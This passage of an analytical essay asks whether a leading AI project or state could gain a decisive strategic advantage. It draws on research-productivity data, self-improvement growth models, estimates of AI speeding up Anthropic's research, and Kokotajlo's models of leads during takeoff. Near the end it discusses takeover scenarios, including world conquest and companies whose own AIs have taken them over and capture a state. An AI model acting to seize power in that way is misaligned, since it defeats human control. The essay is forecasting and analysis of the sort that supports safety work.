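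Nuclear weapons also involve a threshold, because a chain reaction needs a critical mass. I would add the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, which makes five of the ten events. A cable that doesn't reach the other side carries no messages, and on one attempt the cable broke after the ship had laid more than a thousand miles of it.

A technology may need to cross a much higher threshold to make a strategic difference than to work at all. The first working transatlantic telegraph cable lasted about a month and took 16 hours to send a message of 98 words. That was much faster than a ship, which took over a week, but the ship was still faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words.

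Some of the other large jumps happened because somebody pushed hard on a measure that few people cared about, and they gave their owners little power. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship but never filled its cargo holds and ran at a loss for years. In the First World War, Germany's Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air, when the previous record was about one mile, but it could only hit targets the size of a city.

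Of the 88 discontinuities, 73 were in what the researchers call product features, such as the size of a ship, which are desirable but not the product's main purpose. Six other trends measured roughly how well a product did its main job, and these had only two discontinuities, neither large. This supports Christiano's view that progress is smoother where people are directly trying to achieve it, though six trends are not many. Grace lists the effect of effort as a question she would still like to investigate.

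A jump may also signal faster progress to come. The rate of progress changed sharply in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. For example, the highest temperature at which any known material could superconduct rose by 0.41 degrees a year before a jump in 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. Grace calls this pattern a quick observation that somebody should check before relying on it.

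The study included two trends in AI, and neither had a substantial discontinuity. The ratings of the best chess programs rose smoothly enough between 1984 and 2018 that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, a 2012 neural network that made important progress in recognising images, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend. Smooth progress can still cross a threshold. Even if a chess program's rating rises by the same amount every year, there will be one year in which it first beats the world champion.

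### Milestones in AI forecasts

Forecasters need to decide in advance which thresholds to watch for. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, mostly uses comparisons with human experts. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts when AI will reach a series of milestones, which later updates define more precisely. Three of them are:

- An *Automated Coder* is an AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.
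- A *Superhuman AI Researcher* is good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI.
- *Superintelligence* is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

In August 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that it would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress substantially. They had changed their forecasts after METR estimated how much AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research.

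It is hard to tell what level of capability these milestones require. To predict the arrival of an Automated Coder, the group originally extrapolated METR's time horizons until they reached a level that seemed high enough. In the April update, Kokotajlo lowered the 80% time horizon he thought necessary from three years to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He assumed that time horizons double every four months. At a steady pace, they would take about six months to grow from one year to three, so this change alone brought the milestone six months closer. In total, his forecast moved roughly a year and a half earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

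By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they did not know which time horizon corresponded to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one did. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers, by estimating how long the speed-up minus one takes to double. For example, if AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast, this figure is 0.5, and two doublings bring it to 2, which means engineers are three times as fast. This measure is closer to what they care about, but somebody still has to decide how large a speed-up counts as an Automated Coder.

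The definition also describes a choice that no company has to make, because a company can employ engineers and use AI at the same time. Just before the milestone, AI without engineers is worth slightly less to the company than engineers without AI, and just afterwards it is worth slightly more. Since the company uses both, its output may hardly change. A rival a month behind could have almost the same capability without having reached the milestone.

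Full automation might be a real threshold if a few tasks that only people can do are holding up everything else. Christiano doubts this. He expects that people will be improving a process's output only modestly by the time they drop out of it completely. If he is right, full automation is one point on a gradual curve, and forecasters could reasonably have chosen another nearby.

Human experts are a convenient standard because we already know roughly what they can do, but what an actor needs for a decisive advantage depends on its opponents. Sotala's hypothetical AI with an unstoppable biological weapon but mediocre logistics skills would not count as superintelligent. A superintelligent AI might still be unable to find a rival's submarines, because it lacked the necessary sensors or because this was one of the few exceptions that "virtually all" allows.

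## Why ideas cost more near a threshold, and how AI changes the cost

The fourth premise is that ideas take more time and money to find as an actor gets closer to a threshold. Research does get more expensive as a field matures, but it is less clear that it gets especially expensive just before a capability starts to work. AI might also lower the cost of research faster than growing difficulty raises it.

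### Research productivity in chips, crops and medicine

In 2020, the economists Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb published measurements of *research productivity*, the rate of progress per unit of research effort. One of their main examples is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Chip companies kept up this pace from 1971 to 2014, but only by putting far more people and money into research. In 2014, a unit of effort produced about one-eighteenth as much progress as in 1971.

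The philosopher Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. People catch the easy fish first, and each later catch takes longer. Besides the chip result, he cites other researchers' findings on agriculture and medicine. In developed countries, spending on agricultural research rose by more than 60% after inflation between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%. A billion dollars of medical research led to over forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s.

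These figures imply roughly the following annual rates:

| Domain | Fall in research productivity | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 6.5% |
| Crops, 1971–1991 | almost half | 3% |
| New drugs, 1950s–2000s | at least 40-fold | 7% |

The rates are not strictly comparable because the figures for chips and crops measure percentage growth, while the figure for drugs counts approvals. Approvals also became more expensive because regulators asked for more testing. Still, the trend over decades is in the same direction in all three domains.

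### A threshold that needs fifty ideas

An increase over time in the effort needed to find ideas is different from an increase near a particular threshold. Suppose a capability needs fifty ideas, the first takes a day to find, and each later idea takes 10% longer than the one before. Finding all fifty takes 1,164 days. The first ten take 16 days, and the last ten take 721, or 62% of the total.

If each idea takes 10% more work than the one before, the last ten always account for most of the work, whether or not a threshold is near. For a capability that needed a hundred ideas, the last ten would take 61% of the total work. A researcher who gave up after thirty ideas, nowhere near a threshold, would have spent 65% of the time on the last ten.

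The research productivity data therefore support only part of the premise. They show that later ideas take more effort than earlier ones, but not that the effort rises faster just before something starts to work. The effort needed to reach a threshold depends mainly on how many ideas come before it and how steeply the effort rises from one idea to the next. If each idea took 1% more effort than the one before, the last ten of fifty would take 24% of the total, only slightly more than the 20% they would take if every idea required the same effort.

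Transistor counts on chips doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while the research needed for a doubling rose 18-fold, so each doubling took about 14% more research than the previous one. This moderate increase was manageable for four decades because the industry could keep increasing its research budget.

### Bostrom's recalcitrance

Bostrom's word for how hard it is to make a system more intelligent is *recalcitrance*. *Superintelligence 6*, another part of Katja Grace's notes on his book, gives his equation:

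rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system. If effort doubles while recalcitrance triples, progress slows by a third.

Bostrom thought recalcitrance could fall as well as rise. It rises steeply when people try to improve human intelligence through diet and public health, because the big gains come early. He expected genetic enhancement to become easier while the methods improved, then harder later. Copying a human brain into a computer would probably become easier just after the first success, when researchers could start editing software and spend less time scanning tissue. He also thought recalcitrance might be very low for AI software if one key insight came last, after everything else was ready. That would be close to the opposite of the fourth premise, since the idea that crosses the threshold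 would be worth far more than the effort it took.

Grace accepted that a last key insight was conceivable, but she thought this rarely happened on a large scale and saw no reason to expect it of AI. Bostrom had also suggested that a human-level AI could improve quickly by reading the whole internet or by running on much more hardware. Grace replied that developers would probably have used up both advantages before reaching human level. She was right about the internet, since language models learned from an enormous amount of online text well before they could match experts.

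### When AI does the research

Now suppose an AI is looking for the fifty ideas, and each idea it finds makes it faster at finding the next. Each idea is still 10% harder to find than the one before.

| Gain in research speed from each idea | Days for all fifty ideas | Days for the last ten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,164 | 721 |
| 5% | 194 | 80 |
| 10% | 50 | 10 |
| 15% | 21 | 1.4 |

With a 5% gain, progress still slows near the threshold, though much less than before. At 10%, the two effects cancel and every idea takes a day. At 15%, the ideas come faster and faster, and the last ten take less than a day and a half in total, even though they are the hardest.

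Economists write the same relationship in a more general form:

g = c × Rᵃ ÷ Tᵇ

- *g* is the growth rate of the technology, such as 40% a year.
- *T* is the level the technology has reached. For AI software, this could be how much useful work a given computer can do.
- *R* is the amount of research effort.
- *a* measures how much extra effort helps. It is 1 if twice the effort produces twice the progress, and lower if researchers duplicate one another's work.
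- *b* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Whenever *T* doubles, the same effort produces progress at a rate 2ᵇ times lower.
- *c* is a constant that depends on the units.

Here, Tᵇ plays roughly the role of Bostrom's recalcitrance, and Rᵃ that of his optimization power.

While people do the research, *R* grows only as fast as developers can hire. But suppose that AI does all of it on a fixed stock of computers, and that software twice as good does twice as much research. Then R = N × T, where *N* stands for the amount of computing power. Substituting this into the equation gives:

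g = c × Nᵃ × Tᵃ⁻ᵇ

Since *c* and *N* are fixed, the outcome depends on how *a* compares with *b*. If *a* is larger, every software improvement raises the growth rate, and progress accelerates. If *b* is larger, progress slows even though the researchers keep getting better. If *a* and *b* are equal, growth continues at a constant percentage rate.

If *a* is 1, the 14% increase per doubling for chips implies a *b* of about 0.2. That is well below 1, so chip progress would have accelerated sharply if every doubling of transistors had doubled chip research. Progress didn't accelerate this way because people did the research, and better chips helped them only somewhat.

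Crops look much less promising. If yields were growing by 2% a year, for example, *b* would be about 1.6. Progress would then slow down even if doubling wheat yields also doubled the amount of research.

Bostrom defines *crossover* as the point beyond which a system's own work contributes most of its further improvement. Grace illustrates how far an ordinary company is from this point. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster, and its employees spend 0.5% of their working time searching. The company saves 0.05% of its working time, so its next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback is too small to notice, and it becomes strong only when a product does most of the work of improving itself.

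### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad uses diminishing returns to argue against the *singularity hypothesis*, the claim that self-improving AI will become smarter at an accelerating rate until it far exceeds human intelligence. He argues that ideas run out because of the problem itself, no matter who is working on it. Human research has slowed partly because researchers have so much existing knowledge to learn. An AI can cope with that better, but it has the same ideas left to find. Even a small fall in research productivity, he adds, becomes very large when it compounds over many rounds of self-improvement.

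This is true, but gains in research ability compound as well. Ideas became harder at the same rate in every row of the table above, yet the total time ranged from three weeks to over three years. Thorstad's argument requires difficulty to compound faster than ability, and his best-documented example, chips, doesn't suggest that it would.

He is more convincing when he asks for strong evidence that acceleration would last. He notes that in one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18 months. A well-known 1960 model of world population growth worked in much the same way and gave an infinite population in 2026. An AI could satisfy the condition for acceleration at first and later stop satisfying it, because *a* and *b* might change.

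Thorstad also concedes that diminishing returns may not matter much for research that goes only "a hop, skip or jump" beyond current knowledge. This weakens the objection when it is applied to a decisive advantage. A project that is ten ideas short of breaking its rivals' defences may succeed before diminishing returns set in, even if they set in long before an AI could become a thousand times smarter than people.

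### Experiments and computing power

The condition above assumes that research requires only thinking. Thorstad points out that a process can't run faster than its slowest part allows. If AI makes nine-tenths of the work almost instantaneous but can't speed up the rest, the whole job gets at most ten times faster.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, expects this to affect some fields much more than others. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year worldwide, while the research effort AI could supply was growing at least 25-fold a year. The second figure combines a 2.5-fold annual increase in computers for running AI with a tenfold annual fall in the computing power needed for a given level of ability. At that rate, an 18-fold increase in effort, which took the chip industry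 43 years, would take about 11 months. Forethought expects the fastest progress in fields where researchers can rely on reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics, computer science and computational biology. It expects slower progress in drug development and particle physics, because their experiments are slow or expensive.

AI research lies in between. Its experiments run on computers, so researchers don't have to wait for patients to recover or crops to ripen, but developers have a limited number of computers. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times computing power for research to the power 0.45. Under this formula, ten times as much labour on the same computers produces about 3.5 times as much progress.

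This makes the condition for acceleration stricter. With computing power fixed, an AI that becomes twice as good a researcher speeds up progress by only 46%, so each doubling must make further ideas less than 46% harder to find. Chip research would still meet this condition, because its ideas get only 14% harder to find with each doubling. But if labour in a field had an exponent of 0.1, with clinical trials or test flights accounting for the rest, doubling the labour would speed up progress by only 7%. Progress in that field would not accelerate even if ideas got harder to find as slowly as they do in chip research.

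The formula may be too pessimistic about AI, because more efficient software also reduces the computing power that many experiments need. But some ideas show most of their benefit only in large experiments. Tom Davidson, who writes for Forethought, gives an example with made-up numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026). A new design might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run and 4 times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. A company that couldn't get more computers would never see most of that benefit. Davidson thinks this slows AI research only slightly, though his conclusion depends on a guess about how companies measure the value of their ideas.

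### How fast Anthropic's research is going

The best recent evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff examined internal data for eleven weeks and interviewed about fifteen employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

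Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. The tasks mostly have clear answers, so the result may not carry over to messier work. METR reported no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, though Anthropic withheld the analysis behind this.

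If the estimate is right, AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). A model's ability depends on the computing power used to train it and on ideas for using that power better. If each had contributed half of the earlier progress, and computing power kept growing at its old rate, ideas would have to come three times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

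Finding those ideas takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, doubling the rate of discovery takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Faster researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner, so they need still more help to keep up the pace. Cotra therefore guesses that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. Employees' informal estimates of their own speed-up come to about twelve times.

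By Cotra's account, Anthropic has to keep making its researchers more productive just to stay at double speed, so new ideas there still take more and more effort to find.

Tadepalli disputes how much of the acceleration is due to AI. A company whose researchers become faster has a good reason to buy them more computing power for experiments, and he calculates that AI's share falls below half once he accounts for that extra computing power. In his formula, progress triples if labour and computing power both triple, but if computing power stays the same, labour has to rise more than sevenfold to triple progress. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but Tadepalli's argument is about computing power for experiments.

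This disagreement also affects how much we can learn about bottlenecks. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson argues that a doubling driven by labour refutes economists who expected a shortage of computing power to prevent any large speed-up, although the shortage could still appear later. If Tadepalli is right that the company avoided the shortage by spending money, the assessment is weaker evidence against those economists.

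The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suggests instead that Anthropic may have got the same one-time benefit as OpenAI, only later. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, around the time the company started using reinforcement learning to teach models to reason at length. Nobody thought that AI assistants were responsible then. Anthropic's models showed a similar change only in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* supports the link between reasoning models and the earlier speedup. Progress sped up on three of its four measures, and in the best-fitting trends, reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models.

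In nostalgebraist's account, researchers found a new research area that still had plenty of easy discoveries. That would help progress but would not show that AI had made research easier. This explanation seems plausible for the start of Anthropic's acceleration, but METR thinks other factors played a larger role in late 2025, and it had evidence about that period that nostalgebraist could not see.

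A small experiment avoids some of these problems by keeping the task the same. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program for training models run faster. METR randomly gave them one of two Anthropic models, the older Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. This pilot used a single task and doesn't show how much harder the next result will be, but it does measure the human effort needed to get a given result, which is what the fourth premise is about.

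### OpenAI's pretraining data

In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word or word fragment in a huge collection of text. *Pretraining loss* measures how poorly it predicts text that it hasn't seen. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) illustrates this with the sentence "I really like chocolate". You give the model the first three words, look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and take the negative natural logarithm. The loss is the average of this number over many words. A model that gives the right word a 25% chance has a loss of 1.39 on that word, and one that gives it a 50% chance has a loss of 0.69.

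On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which gives the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 on code kept out of their training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. This means the typical probability that a model gave to the right answer rose by about 2% a year before February 2026 and by 17% a year afterwards.

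Pretraining should show diminishing returns to ideas and resources, because under the usual scaling laws each further drop in loss takes a larger multiple of computing power than the last. Yet a chart of OpenAI's pretraining loss over time shows progress speeding up. Raschka would like to see loss plotted against the computing power that went into each model. Without that, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI found better ideas or used more computing power with the same ones.

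The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks ordinary events may explain most of the change. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research paying off at once, so the company would have had a stock of unused ideas and computing power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, which fits this account. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape could be an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that it had little unseen code to test on.

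Even if the measurements are sound, loss leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* but warned that it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Ivanov found a similar pattern in models that anybody can download. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, he reports that among reasoning models with the same loss, capability still rose about half as fast as it did among the best such models overall.

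The trend in loss can also break without a matching break in measured capability. Techkoll reported this in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) for OpenAI's loss and two broad measures of capability. METR's researchers hypothesize that models may differ in how well they use long answers to work through a problem, which loss doesn't capture.

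OpenAI's experience shows a limit to the fourth premise. For almost three years, the company made little progress in pretraining but still improved its models a great deal, because it found easier ideas in reinforcement learning. When ideas become hard to find in one domain, an actor can switch to another domain if it leads to the same capability. This works well for general AI ability, but it may not work for finding submarines, where an actor that runs out of sensor ideas it has the resources to pursue can't make up for it with better logistics.

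Pachocki thinks AI could contribute to a burst of new training methods as early as 2027. Such a burst would be better evidence than the loss curve that AI reduces the computing power and human work needed to find new ideas, particularly if OpenAI also published how much of each the discoveries took.

### The price of breaking HAWK

One discovery from 2026 has a known cost. HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that even quantum computers could not forge, had survived two years of expert review. In July, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves the scheme's key strength. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With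 Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

Each unit of key strength doubles the attacker's work, so halving the strength from 128 units to 64, for example, makes an attack about 18 billion billion times easier. A single idea therefore removed most of the protection the scheme's designers had intended, which is the kind of jump the threshold premise predicts.

The idea came quickly, but it wasn't obviously cheap. At $85 an hour, roughly what Mercor paid its experts on average in 2025, $100,000 buys almost 1,200 hours of human work, or about seven months for one person. It would buy less of a good cryptographer's time, because they cost more. Even so, a small team might have found the attack for a similar sum if it had known there was one to find. HAWK's reviewers missed the attack, but they didn't know there was one.

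The $100,000 also excludes the researcher's salary and the cost of developing the model. More importantly, it excludes any failed attempts. If the model had also failed on nineteen other schemes at the same cost each, the idea would really have cost $2 million.

A single price also doesn't show how the cost rises. HAWK was fairly new, and two years is a short time in cryptography, so some of the easier attacks may not have been found yet. A better test would be to give the same model a scheme that experts have been attacking for thirty years and measure the cost of the next idea.

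## Whether a lead lasts as progress speeds up

A rival needs the same ideas as the leader but gets them later. How much this delay matters depends on how fast everyone is progressing. Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that when progress speeds up, a short lead gives as much advantage as a long one used to.

### Thirty years in the industrial era

Kokotajlo applied chess's Elo ratings, in which a player rated 400 points above another wins about 90% of their games, to military history. He guessed that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than Poland, and also about 400 points stronger than the whole world of 1910 combined. He thought that several times in the past 300 years, one state could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. In one of his examples, iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, by which he roughly meant that one new ship could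 have beaten the entire old fleet.

No state ever got 30 years ahead of all the others. But if progress is 10 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, 3 years bring as much change as 30 did then. At 100 times the speed, 0.3 years do. Technology companies often have leads of 0.3 to 3 years. Kokotajlo concluded that a project that started a soft takeoff with such a lead and kept it for a few years might be able to take over the world.

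Readers questioned the history. One thought the Germany of 1939 could hardly have fought in 1910 without the trade and supply networks it relied on. Kokotajlo answered that it could have conquered western Europe before its economy collapsed, or else reorganised its economy within a year or two and then conquered the world. The reader replied that the tanks would have run out of fuel first, because the industry of 1910 could not have supplied them, and Kokotajlo conceded that this might be right. Another reader pointed out that the 30-year figure comes from great powers, which already held a sizeable share of the world's resources. A project that spends a billion dollars a year has about a hundred-thousandth of world output and would have to double about 17 times to match the rest of the world. This objection seems stronger, although Kokotajlo could point to Cortés, who also started very small.

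Kokotajlo also needed to explain how one project could stay ahead when the rest of the world does far more research. In his model, each project discovers ideas and either publishes or hoards them. Everybody can use the published ideas, but only the discoverer can use a hoarded one until somebody else finds it independently. The project with the largest hoard therefore has the most ideas to work with, even if its rivals together discover many more. If having more ideas also speeds up a project's research, the leader's hoard grows faster than anyone else's.

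Kokotajlo thought that investors or a government might fund such a project for about five years without needing a profit, and that leaks and spying would speed up much less than research. In his sketch of a takeoff, the leader starts a year ahead and is still six months ahead midway through. He equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. If progress were 10 to 100 times the old speed, six months would equal 5 to 50 years, so at the slower end the lead would fall well short of Kokotajlo's 30-year standard.

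### Two cars on a ramp

Kokotajlo found the main mistake himself a few months later. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explains that he had confused the number of ideas the leader has that a rival lacks (a lead in ideas) with the time the rival will take to reach the leader's current position (a lead in time).

He compares two projects that hoard everything to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. If each car gains three metres per second of speed every second, the first is 13.5 metres ahead when the second sets off and 76.5 metres ahead seven seconds later. The distance has grown almost sixfold, but the second car is still three seconds behind.

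Real projects get most of their ideas from other people. Kokotajlo's example is a leader that discovers 10% of its new ideas itself and takes the other 90% from public research. Public research speeds up both the leader and the project behind it. The leader's advantage in ideas still grows slightly, but the project behind needs much less time to reach the leader's current position.

When progress speeds up, a leader can get further ahead in ideas while its lead in time shrinks. Suppose that 46 ideas become public every year, the leader finds five more that it keeps secret, and the follower finds four that it also keeps secret. The follower gains 50 ideas a year, so if it is 100 ideas behind, it is two years behind. If all discovery then becomes ten times faster, the leader finds 50 private ideas in the next year and the follower finds 40, so the lead grows to 110 ideas. But the follower now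 gains 500 ideas a year, so it can reach the leader's current position in less than three months. A two-year lead would now require 1,000 ideas, and since the lead grows by only ten ideas a year, that would take another 89 years.

Kokotajlo concluded that, for a leader responsible for only a small share of all progress, keeping a three-year lead through a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century. A decisive advantage becomes less likely as research is spread more widely. He still thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a multi-year takeoff would probably get one.

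We can check this guess with the same numbers. Thirty years of progress at the old pace comes to 1,500 ideas. If the leader hoards 30% of new ideas and the follower hoards none, the leader gets 1,500 ahead in ten years when 500 new ideas appear each year, and in one year when 5,000 do. Kokotajlo's guess therefore works at the top of his range of speeds, 100 times the industrial pace, but at the bottom of the range a takeoff of a few years would be too short to build that lead.

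A leader that sells its best research tools helps its followers catch up. In a short EA Forum post, Whitfill imagines that OpenAI trains GPT-6, which trains GPT-7, which trains GPT-8. A fast follower could then use GPT-8 to train GPT-9, having spent far less than OpenAI to get there. The leader could keep GPT-8 to itself, but would then forgo the income from selling it.

### A year's lead when ideas get harder

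In Kokotajlo's model, all ideas are equally hard to find. The result changes if later ideas are harder to find, as in the earlier example of a capability that needs fifty ideas, each of which takes 10% more effort than the one before. Suppose the first idea takes one unit of effort, two projects each put in 100 units a year, and the leader started a year before the follower.

| Ideas the follower has | Ideas the leader is ahead | Leader's lead in time |
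|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 1 year |
| 10 | 17 | 1 year |
| 20 | 10 | 1 year |
| 30 | 5 | 1 year |
| 40 | 2 | 1 year |
| 49 | 1 | 1 year |

The leader still crosses the threshold a year before the follower, and nobody else has the capability during that year. The follower has almost as many ideas, but the fiftieth alone takes 107 units of work, more than a year's worth.

If AI arrives just as the leader crosses the threshold and gives both projects ten times as much research effort, the follower finds the fiftieth idea in about five weeks. If only the leader gets the AI, the follower still needs a year, and the leader finds about six more ideas in that time. That is a small gain for ten times the effort, though it could matter a great deal if one of the six completes another capability.

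The result is very different if each idea also speeds up research by 15%. A leader starting at one unit of effort a day then finds all fifty ideas in about three weeks. A follower that started only a week later has found 20 by then. So at the threshold, a follower a year behind may be missing one idea, while a follower a week behind may be missing thirty.

### How far behind today's rivals are

Measurements of the US lead over China in AI differ. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. In May 2026, CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind. A November headline by Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible gap at up to nine months. Yet Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity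 in AI Model Performance* (2026) reported that the two countries' best models were only 2.7% apart, according to Stanford University's AI Index.

The same lag in months is a larger gap in ability when progress is faster. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, the best models have gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length. A seven-month lag is about 3.5 points at the slower rate and about 8 at the faster one.

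Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anybody can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points and four months. At 14 points a year, 8 points would take almost seven months to make up, so the leading models have probably been improving faster than 14 points a year. Kokotajlo's correction would lead us to expect this, since the same gap in ability now takes less time to close. But it is hard to tell whether leads in time have shrunk, because CAISI, using different tests, put the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 twice as far behind as Epoch AI's average.

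### What a leader could do with the time

A reader asked Kokotajlo whether the power to take over the world would depend on a lead in ideas rather than in time. He answered "Maybe" and called his own model "a bit janky". He had assumed that the lead in time matters, but that a shorter lead is enough when progress is faster. In effect this already counts ideas, because a lead of 30 years during slow progress is equivalent to one of 0.3 years during fast progress only if both periods contain the same number of discoveries. Kokotajlo suggested checking whether the lead needed for conquest had historically shortened in step with the rising number of new ideas per year, but he had no data on this.

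If capabilities have thresholds, counting ideas is not enough to measure the value of a lead either. In the table above, a lead of 25 ideas gives the leader nothing it can use, while a lead of one gives it a capability that nobody else has. The lead in time determines how long the leader is the only one with that capability, which is valuable only if the leader can accomplish something with it in that time.

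In a 2025 discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Kokotajlo described how the leader in AI might use its advantage. It would try to slow its rivals down with weapons or political manoeuvres devised by its AI. A company might persuade the government to merge all American AI computers into one national project to beat China, and put its own managers in charge. It could also sell drugs, films and software, spend the money on minerals and factories, and build robots that build more robots. He estimated that at 100 times the normal speed, a six-month lead would be worth 50 years of military progress.

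Davidson, whose essay they were discussing, accepted part of this. He estimated that if AI software improved explosively, a six-month lead might be like having a thousand times as many researchers, who also think four times as fast and are much smarter. But he expected factories to grow more slowly. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) describes a hypothetical company that has acquired $1 trillion of machinery and other physical capital and has nine months left before a rival matches its AI. The rest of the world owns about $400 trillion. To overtake the rest of the world, the company would have to double its capital every month, which would give it $512 trillion. Davidson expected a doubling time of about a year once AI could do all human work, which would give the company $1.7 trillion.

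During the discussion Davidson became less confident, though he would still bet against the company. He decided the clock should start later, when the leader's AI would be much better and might make factories double faster.

Kokotajlo also made a concession. He had suggested that Israel could outgrow the world if it were six months ahead. But when he assumed that Israel had 5% of the world's computing power, he realised that the United States, with more than ten times as much, would catch up too quickly. To make the example work, he had to stipulate that the United States would still need six months to catch up.

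### States and companies

Christiano doubted that a small group could outpace the rest of the world, but he thought a large state might. Kokotajlo's review quotes him as saying it "wouldn't be crazy for a major world power to pull ahead" technologically and eventually win a war easily. Christiano also expected this to take less and less time as progress accelerates.

He didn't think a company could do the same, because it has to fund itself. A company normally sells the use of its inventions and spends the money on making more. One that keeps them all to itself has less to spend than its competitors and falls behind. It also can't buy more computers than everyone else combined. If computers are that valuable, the world already spends a large share of its income on them, and a buyer that could outspend the rest of the world would be more like a coalition of states than a company.

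Kokotajlo agreed that states were more likely to succeed and proposed one way they could do it. A government could tax the booming AI industry to fund a project that keeps its discoveries secret. The project would sell nothing, but its budget would grow with the industry. He also thought Christiano had overlooked the possibility that a company could take control of a state instead of fighting it, using lobbying, activism and perhaps some dirty tricks. He was mostly thinking of companies whose own AIs had already taken them over.

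Forethought gives an economic reason to expect a large state's lead to grow. If AI can do all work, an economy can spend its output on more AI workers, who produce more output. A larger economy would then grow faster than a smaller one. As an invented example, suppose each country's annual growth rate is 1% for every trillion dollars of its output. One country starts with $2 trillion and another with $1 trillion. After 40 years the first is six times as large as the second, and after 49 years it is 51 times as large. The smaller country is always exactly 50 years behind, so the pattern is the same as in Kokotajlo's example of the two cars.

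This assumes the countries don't trade. If the other countries trade with each other, they grow as one large economy, and the leader has to produce more than half of the world's output to outgrow them. The United States produces about a quarter. Davidson notes that Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and calculates that a similar rise would bring the American share to about 70%. He doubts the United States would make the effort to stop other countries from copying its technology. A company would be better coordinated, but it would first have to get a monopoly on the best AI and then keep the government from stepping in.

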